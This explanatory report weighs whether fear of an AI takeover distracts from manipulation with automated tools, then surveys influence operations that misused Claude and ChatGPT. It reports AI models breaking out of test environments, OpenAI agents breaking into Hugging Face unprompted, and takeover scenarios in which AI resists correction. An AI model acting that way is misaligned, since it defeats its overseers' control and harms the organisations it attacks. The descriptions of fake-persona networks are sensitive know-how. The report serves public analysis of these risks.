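# Does fear of an AI takeover distract from the manipulation of people with automated tools today?

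## What are the two fears, and when was one first called a distraction from the other?

Two fears about artificial intelligence (AI) compete for the public's attention. One is that AI systems may slip out of human control in the future and take power. The other is about how people who have or want power use automated tools today. Companies, governments, political campaigns and swindlers already use them to sway others, single them out and keep them hooked on a screen. The distraction claim, which critics have made since about 2016, is that concern about an AI takeover reduces the attention or resources given to present harms, meaning damage of any size that AI systems already in use are doing now. Its earliest versions were about discrimination, and a TED talk in 2017 added manipulation.

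### Takeover, and three kinds of manipulation

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. It could happen even if nobody builds a malicious machine, because training is imprecise and may give a system different goals from the ones its developers intended. If the system is capable enough to plan, it will tend to resist correction, because it can't reach its goals if people switch it off or retrain it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has warned of this for years, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that AI systems will keep getting better at working around obstacles, and that humans will eventually be obstacles unless developers get the goals exactly right. Most of the public argument is about extinction, but a takeover could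 also leave everyone alive and permanently without a say. Both outcomes are existential risks, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

This report covers three kinds of manipulation. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, such as a network of fake accounts whose owners pose as local voters. Targeted persuasion, or microtargeting, means using data about a person or small group to choose or write a message for them. Engagement optimisation means designing a product or ranking its content to maximise clicks, replies, viewing time or return visits. A company can do this without caring what its users believe.

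Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is a narrower term for attempts that work by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A sign at a supermarket checkout offering chocolate at half price is persuasion, since a parent in the queue can read it, do the sum and decide. A rack of sweets at the eye level of a four-year-old is closer to manipulation. It deceives nobody, but it works by making the child whine just as the parent is about to pay, and the parent's opinion of chocolate hardly matters. The line isn't sharp, and it's hard to classify a true message that the sender picked because data suggested the reader was lonely. The distinction still matters, because evidence that a chatbot changes minds with accurate arguments shows that it persuades people, but not that it manipulates them.

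### The complaint before 2023

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a San Francisco conference that the worst case for AI was widespread unemployment, not killer robots, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). Ng ranked the dangers but did not say that one distracted from the other. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made that stronger claim in June 2016 in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than people had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. Crawford called this worry "a distraction" from the sexism and racism that developers were building into systems already in use. That same year, Crawford and Calo told scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that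 fears about the future were distracting them from the risks of deployed systems.

So the word was already in use when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci spoke at a TED event in New York in September 2017. Her talk, *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads* (2017), opens with the Terminator, which she calls "a distant threat". She says people should most fear how those in power will use AI to control and manipulate them in ways they may not notice.

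Much of Tufekci's talk explains why the online equivalent of her sweets rack example is worse. A shop has limited room by the till, and every customer sees the same sweets. An online platform can reach billions of people, infer each person's weaknesses from data, and show each one a message that nobody else sees. Tufekci imagines an advertiser selling plane tickets to Las Vegas. Advertisers used to guess at a likely group, such as men between 25 and 35. With machine learning, the advertiser supplies records of past buyers, and the software finds patterns that predict a purchase, in a form that not even its programmers can read. If one of those patterns picked out people with bipolar disorder who were about to enter a manic phase, when many overspend, the advertiser would be exploiting their illness without knowing it. The case is hypothetical, but Tufekci reports that a computer scientist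 who heard it was troubled and told her afterwards that he had predicted the onset of mania from social media posts and had not published the work.

Tufekci's evidence from real life is uneven. After she watched Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube, the site began to autoplay white supremacist videos, each more extreme than the last, and a video on vegetarianism led to one on veganism. This is one viewer's experience, and because YouTube keeps its algorithm secret, she can only guess that it plays extreme material because that keeps people watching. On microtargeting, she quotes a Trump campaign official who said that in 2016 the campaign used Facebook posts visible only to chosen recipients to discourage some of them from voting, including Black men in cities such as Philadelphia. This is good evidence that the campaign tried to discourage voting, but her only evidence of the effect is the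 campaign's own modelling.

The best figure in Tufekci's talk comes from Facebook's own experiment on 61 million Americans during the 2010 elections. The company showed some of them an election-day notice with small pictures of friends who had voted. The notice, shown once, brought out 340,000 extra voters, a figure the researchers confirmed against the voter rolls. That is roughly one for every 180 people in the experiment. The notice was honest and urged people to do something most of them approve of, but Tufekci worried that a platform might one day show such a notice only to supporters of one candidate, and nobody outside the company would know.

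She also argues that either Facebook, then worth nearly half a trillion dollars, is a giant con whose advertisements don't work, or its power to influence people is of great concern. I don't think those are the only options. An advertiser might reply that a campaign for boots can pay for itself if a few viewers in a thousand buy a pair, which is a long way from steering an election.

François Chollet, a Google researcher who doubted that superhuman AI was coming, also worried about the "highly scalable manipulation of human behavior" by corporations and governments, as Mind Matters reported in *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018). In June 2019 Tom Gruber, who helped create Apple's voice assistant Siri, used Crawford's word in an argument about manipulation. In *What Can AI Do for Humanity?*, Gruber (2019) called general AI "a distraction today". He argued that social media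 companies already had an AI that exploited people at their weakest, and that it was winning.

### 2023 and September 2026

The complaint reached a much larger public in 2023, after two appeals about AI risk. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. In May a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of the major AI companies. Critics of the pause letter included the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who replied with two colleagues that the harms were already here and came from the people and companies deploying automated systems.

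Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also saw little sense in slowing down in 2023. He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that by 2026 he thought the situation "totally different". That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into other organisations' computers.

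Then, on 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon had spent about three years in all at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". People building AI, he wrote, earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put his audience at more than 100 million people overnight. It also noted an old suspicion among sceptics, that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had anticipated this and insisted that the warning was no "marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied in agreement and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. (Some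 later accounts credit that estimate to Coxon. It is Hubinger's.)

Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, the executives joined in. At 10 a.m. New York time, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must pace the development of their models. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Amodei's nearest-term fear was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) might be able to take over the entire internet. The passage appears in NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

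The reply came sooner than the endorsements. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* not to worry about Coxon's scenario, and complained that a decade of doom talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. By October the charge of distraction was back in its familiar form. In a typical passage, Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* says that existential risk deserves some attention, but that fixating on the apocalypse means ignoring the AI that already exists.

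### Which harms do the critics have in mind?

The critics agree that fear of an AI takeover gets too much attention, but they agree much less about which problems get too little. They often put manipulation well below other problems or leave it out.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article in The Intercept, says the neglected harms come mainly from data centres and the use of AI in war. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. The British magazine Prospect lists more problems: machine-made "slop", stolen intellectual property, the energy that data centres use, hidden human labour, lost jobs, and the power of the industry. Disinformation comes near the end, among the things malign actors might do. The computer scientist Terry Winograd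 (2025), in *What's up with AI*, named seven problems from which speculation about the long term "diverts our attention". They include income disparity, surveillance, the erosion of trust in media and institutions, and the displacement of human relationships. Several of the seven are close to manipulation, but Winograd does not list it separately.

Even if Lennard is right that talk of extinction draws criticism away from data centres, that would be no evidence that it also draws criticism away from influence operations.

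People in the AI world like to ask one another for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or cause some other catastrophe. At a conference in Montreal in autumn 2026, Marcus suggested that they think more about "p(dystopia)", and in particular about governments using AI surveillance to stay in power. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who helped organise the conference, thinks the term probably came from a reader of Marcus's newsletter.

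Zuckerman's own version of the dystopia is about where information comes from. Reputable news organisations increasingly block the programs that gather text for AI companies (60 per cent block at least one, against fewer than 10 per cent of misinformation sites), so chatbots draw on whatever remains. When Aengus Bridgman of McGill University and colleagues audited answers about the recent Quebec election, they traced 39 per cent of ChatGPT's voting advice to an error-filled website that an amateur had built as a coding test. That failure involved no manipulator. Bridgman's other case is closer to manipulation. A network of YouTube channels, apparently run to make money, promoted Alberta's secession from Canada with AI-generated videos and drew 40 million views. Albertans then voted about three to one against leaving, so the views are evidence of reach but not of success.

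Contrasting p(dystopia) with p(doom) is odd because the dystopia Zuckerman describes could itself be an existential risk. He argues that a government that learned to manage the public sphere across generations might keep people unfree forever, which would meet the usual definition. The difference between him and the people he calls doomers would then be who ends up in charge.

Tufekci has since widened her own complaint. On 2 December 2025 she gave a keynote lecture to nearly 10,000 people at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The abstract, NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, is mostly about what she calls mechanisms of proof. A well-tailored cover letter used to take effort, so employers could treat one as a sign that the applicant wanted the job. Once anyone can produce one in seconds, employers learn very little from it, even if every applicant is sincere.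 Video offered as an alibi and a familiar voice on the telephone become weaker evidence in the same way. AI can do this damage without being superintelligent, as long as it is good enough and cheap. She spoke on the same theme in London on 4 June 2026 and, according to King's College London's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), also asked what it means for young people to turn to chatbots for company and advice.

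Some of this is manipulation, such as a swindler cloning a grandchild's voice, and some of it, like the cover letters, is not. But the older worry persists. In its *Executive Summary*, Tufekci's research group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, grants that many of the risks of powerful AI deserve attention, but it considers the urgent challenge to be that companies are bringing the business model of social media to chatbots. A few corporations would then own machines that advise, flatter and keep company with billions of people, and could sell that influence to the highest bidder or yield it to the strongest government.

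## What does the distraction argument claim, and does it hold together?

People who call fear of an AI takeover a distraction usually make several claims at once, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that society has a more or less fixed amount of time and money to spend on the harms of AI, so that spending more on takeover leaves less for other harms. The argument would hold together if that were true, but its proponents have asserted it far more often than they have shown it.

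### Four claims and a value judgement

Some critics who call takeover talk a distraction mean that it makes the public worry less about present harms. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggested that technology leaders know they can draw attention away from today's harms by stoking fear of distant calamities. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people alarming headlines, asked what worried them, and found no consistent sign that the headlines reduced concern about present harms.

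Others mean that talk of a takeover diverts lawmaking and money. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accuse company laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, warns against building regulations around a "future fantasy". These critics could be right even if the public is not distracted, because voters may keep worrying about faked videos of politicians while the committee that could act on them spends its session on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the two claims separately. It argues that the survey evidence weighs against the distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

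Another complaint is that talk of an AI takeover misplaces blame. In their reply to the pause letter, on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wrote that language which inflates what automated systems can do "misattributes agency", because the people accountable for a system are its builders. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and another automated system to bomb them once they were at home with their families. Both systems did what the people running them wanted.

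People can blame the wrong party even when they are paying attention to the right problem. A newspaper could cover chatbot scams extensively and still write that "the algorithm" had defrauded the victims. A warning about takeover can also hold people responsible. Jacob Coxon, for example, accused two companies by name in his warning.

Critics also say that the warnings serve the companies that spread them. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation, a passage that Price (2024) quotes and attacks in *Big bang, low bar*. By contrast, according to The Nation, the venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would let established firms shut out their rivals. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding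 Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, reconcile the two claims by suggesting that companies may want regulation, provided it cements their power. In either case, companies could profit from the warnings without drawing attention away from deepfakes.

Even if takeover talk did all four of these things, it would not necessarily be a distraction, because calling it one also means judging that present harms deserve the attention more. An ambulance siren draws a driver's attention from the radio, but nobody calls it a distraction, because the ambulance matters more. Somebody who thinks takeover is likely and near could agree that fear of it takes time away from work on manipulation, and welcome the shift. A critic could still think that too much time goes to takeover even after finding that none had been taken from manipulation.

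### The argument, premise by premise

Most of this debate has taken place in opinion columns and on social media, where nobody has to number their premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did the numbering. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
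- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders aim their legislation at future AI.

Their second premise is that if talk of existential risk has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. The two premises entail the conclusion that it does distract, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

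One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. His affiliation is a good reason to check their examples closely, and some of them are weak.

Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear drove the increase, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the money and the rush to build then caused the fear. They add that even if fear had attracted investors, some of their money might go towards solving present problems. This is plausible. They also argue that the warnings don't depend on an all-powerful machine, since some are about people using AI to make biological weapons. This is less convincing, because those warnings are about misuse and the critics are complaining about warnings of takeover.

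They reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists, as well as AI executives, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Governments have long listened to business leaders in other industries too, such as tobacco and energy, where those leaders usually played down the risks. So AI executives probably owe their prominence to money and power, not to talk of extinction. They concede that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but argue that companies do this in any profitable market and that fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulation. The comparison with tobacco explains why governments listen to executives, but not why AI executives talk up the dangers of their own product, which is what made critics suspicious.

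Their reply on how companies frame the debate is the weakest. It relies mainly on two examples. In February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", after Google had taken the feature offline. Later that year, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Neither example shows what companies talk about when they have a choice, and a company that apologises for an embarrassing picture can still brief ministers about superintelligence. The reply's better point is that frightening people would be a risky way to escape regulation, because frightened voters and politicians tend to want more of it.

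As for legislators, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Extinction can come about in many ways, so people who study it may end up looking at more of AI's problems, not fewer. But they concede that concern about extinction could cause some distraction. For example, a person worried about bias may want developers to clean toxic text out of the training data, which a person worried about extinction may think useless.

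The reconstruction makes the critics' case harder to prove than it needs to be, because it joins four effects in a single premise. A critic needs to show only one of them, if it is big enough. For example, a critic who showed that ministers had shelved a law on political deepfakes to make time for superintelligence would not also have to show that fear had raised the price of AI shares. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support. That is fair to the evidence critics had put forward, but it does not establish that distraction never happens.

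### Finite attention

None of the four effects explains how thinking about one danger would stop people from thinking about another. The one mechanism critics have offered for that comes from *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues that the magazine Noema published in July 2023. Three of the four authors are academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They care about manipulation more than most critics do, and they list people misusing AI to manipulate other people as "perhaps foremost" among its real risks.

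Proponents argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so attention concentrates on a few subjects. Once extinction becomes one of them, it is so terrible in theory that it can distort research funding, company priorities and regulation.

Rules that suit one danger may also be wrong for another. Someone who wants to stop a rogue AI from spreading has reason to restrict the public release of models and their training data. The same restrictions may hamper regulators who want to make AI companies more open or stop them from becoming monopolies. If outsiders can't examine a system, they will struggle to find out whom it manipulates.

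Richards and colleagues go further, claiming that putting existential risk first may impair work on known risks and that the "converse is not true." But an hour spent on voice-cloning scams is also an hour not spent on takeover. For the asymmetry to hold, work on present harms would have to help against takeover, while work on takeover did nothing for present harms. They support the first condition with a good example. People who learn to resist manipulative software now will be harder to fool if a superintelligent system ever tries to persuade them to build its power stations. But their own evidence contradicts the second condition. They grant that some research on existential risk has immediate benefits, such as detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended.

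That leaves the point that attention is finite. An invented example shows how the effect on manipulation depends on whether total attention grows. Suppose that the officials, researchers and campaigners of a small country spend 100 hours a week on AI policy, with 20 on manipulation and none on takeover. Then interest in takeover surges. If the total stays at 100 hours and takeover takes 30, the other subjects share the remaining 70 in the same proportions as before, so manipulation gets a fifth, or 14 hours. If the interest instead brings in new people, the total might rise to 160 hours. If takeover takes 40 of those, manipulation gets a fifth of the remaining 120, which is 24 hours, or 15 per cent of the total.

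| | Before | Fixed total | Growing total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI policy | 100 hours | 100 hours | 160 hours |
| Takeover | 0 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours |
| Manipulation | 20 hours | 14 hours | 24 hours |
| Manipulation's share | 20% | 14% | 15% |

Manipulation's share of the hours fell by about the same amount in both cases, but the number of hours spent on it fell only when the total was fixed. A growing share of headlines or conference sessions about takeover therefore does not show that people are doing less about manipulation. If the other subjects keep the same proportions relative to one another, manipulation loses hours only when takeover uses more hours than it adds to the total.

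Defenders can misuse the same sums. Suppose the total would have reached 160 hours anyway, because ChatGPT had made everyone interested in AI. Without any talk of takeover, manipulation would have kept its fifth of the total, or 32 hours. It got 24, so it lost eight hours a week to takeover even though its own hours rose. This is a problem for Swoboda and colleagues, who cite search trends and grants as signs that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while fear of extinction was rising. Such figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show how fast that interest would have grown without the talk of takeover, and Swoboda and colleagues themselves say ChatGPT set off the boom.

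Some kinds of attention can also expand more easily than others. Newspapers can hire another technology reporter and universities can open another institute, but parliaments can't easily add sitting days and ministers have limited time. Attention to AI takeover may also come at the expense of issues outside AI. Richards and colleagues fear that it will crowd out climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, which could happen without reducing attention to manipulation.

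### Are people the real danger?

The charge of distraction often comes with another argument that bears directly on manipulation. Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is more likely to do it, and sooner. After Coxon's resignation, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) made the same case. It draws on work by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation Rand, who studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as ways AI might cause extinction. All three would need human action, and even then whoever attempted them would face serious obstacles.

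Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It starts from the premise that AI can threaten humanity's existence only where people are reckless, ignorant, selfish or otherwise frail. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings, which they have good reason to do anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to devote much effort to takeover scenarios.

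The argument's last step is its weakest, because a good reason to do one thing is rarely a reason to neglect another. People may also have to study takeover to learn which failings are dangerous, since a regulator who knows only that engineers are sometimes careless doesn't know which kind of carelessness to forbid.

The opening premise has a different problem. If several careful research groups never meet, and their results turn out to be dangerous when someone combines them, it is hard to say who was frail. A defender can answer that failing to talk to one another is also a frailty, and Swoboda and colleagues see some merit in that. But a defender who keeps giving such answers will end up attributing every technological accident to human frailty, which makes the premise too broad to be useful.

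They add that humanity has usually been able to learn from its accidents but might get only one chance with a superintelligent system. Some frailties may also be impossible to fix. Leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after the company had switched off safeguards to see what would happen. The Los Angeles Times columnist concludes that the company's people are the ones to worry about. They do deserve the blame, but the argument leaves out the agents' own behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the rest of us still have reason to ask why the agents did so, which blaming OpenAI does not explain.

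The argument from human frailty works best for influence operations, because somebody has to want one and pay for it. It works less well for engagement optimisation. In Tufekci's Las Vegas example, nobody intends to exploit people on the verge of mania. The people who built and bought that system are still responsible for it, but watching them for signs of malice would not reveal the problem.

### Which should come first?

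In a 2023 editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Nature's editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. The philosopher Huw Price replied that they had overlooked a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

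Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at a supplier warned that freezing weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials objected, the supplier's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100. A 1 in 100 chance of losing seven lives is an expected loss of 0.07 lives per launch, and most people would now say the managers should have waited. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1 in 10 million chance is an expected loss of 800 lives. Price takes 1 in 10 million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept for a technology that might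 end the species.

The two sides therefore don't carry the same burden of proof. Emergency room doctors treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one does far more harm than running an unnecessary test. Similarly, someone who wants takeover studied needs to show only that it isn't wildly improbable, while someone who wants to set it aside has to be very nearly certain that it won't happen. Price thinks Nature's editors couldn't have had the expertise to be that certain.

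One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone command the world's attention by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Richards and colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God, however doubtful his existence, because hell is infinitely bad. Price accepts the worry in general but thinks it doesn't apply here, because leading scientists in the field are raising the alarm and the probabilities they give are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

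Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch don't trust such numbers. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that a poll of experts on something that has never happened collects only opinions, whereas a coin's odds can be tested by tossing it a thousand times. They think the problem gets worse when philosophers multiply those opinions by countless future generations, because the result is so large that no present concern, including human rights, can ever outweigh it. They worry that research on existential risk may take up so much of the money for AI safety that problems such as emotional manipulation are neglected.

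The objection to counting future generations is a good one against arguments that rely on them, but Price's calculation needs only the eight billion people now alive. The objection that the numbers are uncertain also works against the critics, since someone who says that nobody can know the probability of takeover can't consistently claim to know that it is negligible.

Nature's editors also questioned motives, likening the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. But a bad motive does not make a warning false. If a man who sells fire extinguishers tells a householder that her kitchen is on fire, she should still check the kitchen. Motive matters when people can't check a warning and have only the speaker's word, so it is reasonable to give less weight to what AI companies say about their own products. Other warnings come from people with less to gain, such as Hinton, who according to Prospect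 left Google to speak more freely.

The companies don't all have the same interests, either. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, among those who wanted to focus on current problems instead of speculative ones, and a Google vice president helped write the Noema essay. If a commercial interest discredited a warning about takeover, it would discredit much of the distraction argument too.

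The size of the possible loss is a good reason for somebody to work on takeover, but where the next hour would do most good depends on how much that hour would change. A house fire is far worse than a leaking roof, but a family that has already fitted smoke alarms may do better to spend Saturday on the roof. Richards and colleagues similarly say that guessing at a superintelligent system's manipulation tactics yields no concrete steps, whereas teaching people to recognise today's scams does. Price agrees that time and money are limited and recommends working on near and distant risks together, without saying how much each should get. Not all critics want takeover ignored. Jecker and her co-authors argue in *AI and the falling sky* that the headlines divert attention from present threats, but end by asking for existential risk to be taken seriously alongside other urgent concerns.

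The best case for putting present harms first rests on urgency. Lazar and colleagues argued that societies can act on present harms now, whereas a runaway AI would first require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They thought that most people who signed the 2023 statement privately agreed, but that is harder to assume after the warnings from Coxon and Amodei. Lazar and colleagues also said that if industry leaders really believed the danger was that close, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. Amodei and his rivals instead called for a slower pace.

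## How are automated tools used in influence campaigns today, and with what effect?

Urgency is a good reason to put present harms first only if those harms are serious now, and the evidence that influence operations do serious harm is mixed. Operators now use language models for much of their writing, translating and paperwork, and one person can do work that used to take an office of people. But most of the operations investigators have caught reached few real people, and those that reached more usually already had an audience.

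### What the software does and what people do

Influence operations need fake personas, and automated tools can invent one in seconds, with a model writing the biography and an image generator supplying the face. Getting a social media platform to accept the persona takes much longer. GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells propaganda software, admitted in internal documents that building convincing fake accounts in bulk was a bottleneck, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Ohlberg (2026) explains in *Outsourcing Influence* that platforms look for accounts that act in concert, so each fake account has to behave like a separate person, which makes a large network laborious to run. People still decide whom the personas should resemble, based on whose trust the client wants.

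Automated tools save the most labor in writing and translation. In 2016 Russia needed dozens or hundreds of people to write its posts, sometimes in halting English, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Ohlberg says Chinese firms have also struggled to find staff with good foreign languages. People still supply the message. A Kenyan operator described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provided the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Anthropic's model Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets meant to sound spontaneous, many of them praising the energy minister. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

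Posting is easy to automate. One person in Bangladesh, using 29 Claude accounts, had a script that queued fake news videos on YouTube a month ahead. Yet many operations still employ people to post. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found 251 accounts in a network aimed at Taiwan that posted during Chinese office hours and paused for lunch. A Beijing company advertises a "smart" commenting system, but Ohlberg notes that its three main features are for monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

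Campaigns then amplify their posts, using other fake accounts to like, share and comment on them so that they look popular. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. Its dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each politician should get, and someone requested a million for the prime minister. Whoever is paying still decides which politician the software promotes.

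Operators also use AI to report on and assess their work. Those posting about American data centres had ChatGPT write and polish their work reports, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). In the Central African Republic, an operator had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to sack. Operators' own reports are poor evidence of success, because the people who write them want to keep their jobs or contracts. The Istanbul company's dashboard reported engagement in the millions for one Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not check the figure.

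### How far the known campaigns got

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category one covers content that stays within a single community on one platform, and category four covers content that has spread to mainstream media.

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) uses this person's reports to describe a much larger effort. The reports mention 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone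 can download and run on their own computers.

Despite all that work, the public response was tiny. The user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3 per cent, drew over 300 shares or comments. When OpenAI looked for the Takaichi videos on YouTube, the most popular had four views.

Audience size is the wrong measure for some of this work, though, because a campaign can silence someone without persuading any readers. The same teams harassed Chinese dissidents abroad. They claimed to have circulated a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, who was alive, and to have filed thousands of false complaints against another critic, Hui Bo. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted Hui's account, but OpenAI could not confirm why.

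Two of Anthropic's nine cases differed in how far their content reached. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It often rewrote one story with opposite slants for different audiences, and more than 300 fake X accounts promoted the articles. Anthropic found little sign of real readers and put the operation in category two. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to write stories for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017. The station broadcast the stories daily on FM, and local news outlets picked them up. Anthropic put this operation in category four, the highest rating in its report.

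OpenAI came across something close to a controlled test of how much an account's existing audience matters. An operator linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, but they suggest that a fluent post achieves little without an audience.

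GoLaxy is the most alarming case on paper. The company grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its documents list among its clients a Chinese military unit that runs psychological operations against Taiwan. GoLaxy had files on 170 Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, according to an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, reported by The Online Citizen. The company also claimed to have identified the 3,000 or so most important of 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users. GoLaxy used AI mainly to choose targets, before any messages were written.

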